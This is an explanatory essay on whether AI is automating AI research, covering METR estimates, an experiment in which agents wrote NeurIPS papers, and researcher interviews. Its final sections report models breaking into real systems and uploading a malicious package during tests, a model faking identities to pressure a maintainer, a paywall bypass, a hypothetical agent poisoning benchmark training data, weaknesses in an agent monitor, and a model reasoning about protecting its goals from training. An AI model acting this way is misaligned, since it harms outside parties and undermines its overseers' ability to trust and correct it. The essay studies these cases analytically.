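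When a copy of Claude writes training code, the code is used to train a successor, so no copy has to rewrite itself. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might.

Liu and colleagues classify such loops by what improves and where the feedback comes from. The loop can improve a single answer, the model, its harness, the environment in which it practises, or the improver itself. Feedback can come from people, from the environment (for example, when a program passes or fails its tests), or from other AI systems that act as judges. In a fourth category, the system also gets better at producing and interpreting feedback as it gains experience.

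In these terms, Anthropic's loop mainly improves the model, using feedback from people and test results. It also improves the improver if we count the whole laboratory as the improver, because the staff do their next round of research with a better assistant. The loop therefore fits the definition of recursive self-improvement but not the self-modification assumption, as Drexler predicted.

OpenAI has also described one AI system helping to improve a different one. The company said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, which saved researchers several weeks.

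Some experimental systems are much closer to the old idea of seed AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and selects them by their scores on programming benchmarks. But some parts of the search process stay fixed, and Liu and colleagues warn that a system can produce better agents this way without getting better at improving them. In R-Zero, another experimental system, one model sets problems and another learns to solve them, and training improves both in turn.

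These systems show that limited self-modification is possible, but nothing in METR's public account suggests that it caused the doubling of pace at Anthropic.

The single-system assumption is harder to judge. The improvement comes from employees, a large supply of chips and many copies of Claude, so no single AI contains everything the improvement depends on. But the copies share a model, and a company can use a model internally well before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. One of the most useful dates in METR's data was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Capability may therefore be more concentrated than the range of AI products on sale suggests.

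### Research questions without an answer key

METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear answers, but researchers also have to decide which question to ask, what evidence would settle it and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could make these decisions.

One existing method is to submit AI-written papers for blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop at a machine-learning conference. But reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report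 only the accepted ones.

Kirgis and colleagues instead used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. They gave an agent the main research question from each, and the papers' authors later graded what it wrote. The agent couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from, as might happen if a hospital's patients became much older. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 to spend on using the model, credit for experiments on rented chips, and full web access.

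The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first got a 2 and the second a 1. One of the graders, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to step in for only a few problems, such as a bug in the harness. Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators were closer on the overall result, giving a median probability of 30 per cent that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

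The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The agents struggled once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five hours. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered for detecting changed data within fourteen hours, based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then spent the rest of the week on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this step "a huge leap".

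Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although they had the time, money and tools to do so.

Changing the harness and model made little difference. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset. But it spent its entire \$3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

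This is good evidence, but it covers only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the experiment's leaders are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they discuss this as a possible source of bias. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may be out of date. Still, the graders objected mainly to poor judgement about data and experiments, and more time or money would probably not have fixed that.

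A larger test in other sciences had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents running models at the frontier in August 2026 each tried to write follow-up papers to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, with no time limit. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), 21 of the 135 submissions passed the first of three grading stages, which checks research integrity, such as whether the numbers in a paper match the recorded results. None passed all three.

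That may be less bad than it sounds, because an AI model did the grading and a submission fails a stage if it misses any criterion that counts. A published human paper might fail too. But the integrity stage tests something basic, and most submissions didn't get past it.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Developers can train an AI as often as they like on tasks with automatic tests, because each attempt gets a score. The dispute is over whether skill gained this way carries over to the rest of research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. All three also took part in the NeurIPS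 experiment, so their essay and the experiment aren't independent evidence.

AI can improve quickly at a checkable task. Anthropic, for example, gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks the model to make it run faster. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

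Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It took sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed a model the session up to that point, and compared the model's next step with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a better step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This is progress on something harder to check than speed. But using only sessions in which the researcher had gone wrong favours the model, so the test doesn't show how it would compare with the same researchers on an ordinary day.

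People who expect the skill to carry over can also argue that AI research may not need much open-ended work. For example, when researchers try to train a model to reach the same score with less computing power, they can measure their progress with a number. A laboratory could make a lot of progress by trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that improve the number. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is like this. If most of it is, then an AI's failure to write a good conference paper is weak evidence about whether it can speed up AI development.

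The other argument is that AI might learn to judge open-ended work, which would make that work checkable. In the NeurIPS experiment, the AI reviewers recognised many of the faults that the agents failed to correct. If such reviewers are reliable, developers could use their verdicts as a score and train agents to write papers that pass. But the experiment can't show that they are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. One of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

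METR's estimate and the failed papers are compatible. Suppose a researcher takes an hour to choose an experiment and used to take two working days to program it. An AI that can do only the programming still saves nearly all of that time, so research can go much faster while people still supply the judgement. Choosing the experiment becomes the limit only once the programming takes almost no time. In Naam's figures for OpenAI, token use grew far more than the number of experiments. This might be an early sign of such limits, though a shortage of chips could also explain it.

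If judgement remains difficult for AI, AI research may settle at a faster but steady pace instead of continuing to accelerate, and the gains may stay mostly within what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities.

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at companies. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at coding and research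 for their own use.

Twenty-five people are too few to represent the field, and they gave their views before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. The difference between the two groups is also hard to interpret, because researchers at companies see unreleased models but have more reason to believe that their work will change the world.

### Tasks and lasting aims

An agent that works on a research question for six days is pursuing a goal, at least in a modest sense. It plans, notices when a machine has crashed and tries something else. But the agents in the NeurIPS experiment behaved very little like utility maximisers. Both agents running Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than half of their \$3,000 unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again,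 whereas a system doing everything it could to get the paper accepted would have kept working.

This could be a lack of skill rather than drive. Kirgis and colleagues suspect the agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake by spending its money too soon. Either way, people already use systems like these for research engineering, so useful research agents don't have to be anything like perfect maximisers.

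Other agents have pursued their tasks much too hard. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. The models found evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and continued. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

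In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the same model invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Bot Mutiny also describes an episode in ordinary work, when Claude got around a paywall to obtain vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, although nobody had asked it to.

These cases support part of the theory of instrumental convergence, namely that access to other people's computers, data and trust is useful for many tasks and that a capable agent may take it without permission. The cases don't show that the agent has any aim that outlasts the task. A model that breaks into a server to get a file that an exercise requires has no further use for the server once it has the file. A model with a lasting aim, such as making more copies of itself, would have reason to keep its access and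 look for similar opportunities during unrelated work.

An agent doesn't need a lasting aim to cause trouble in AI research. Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to raise the next model's score on a benchmark, and the agent puts the answers into the training data. The new model will then look better than it is, and people may trust it with work it can't do. Good monitoring could catch this, but monitoring has gaps. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this.

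The clearest hint of a longer-term aim comes from GLM-5.3, a Chinese model also tested in *Into the Unknown*. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be trying to protect goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

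This differs from the break-ins because the model's reasoning concerned what would happen after its task ended. It resembles the behaviour Omohundro predicted, in which an AI tries to keep its goals unchanged. But the reasoning appeared only occasionally. A model that tries to remain as its developers intended may also be following what it takes to be their instructions, without having an aim of its own. Researchers could test this by telling the model that its developers now want it to have different goals and seeing whether it still protects the old ones.
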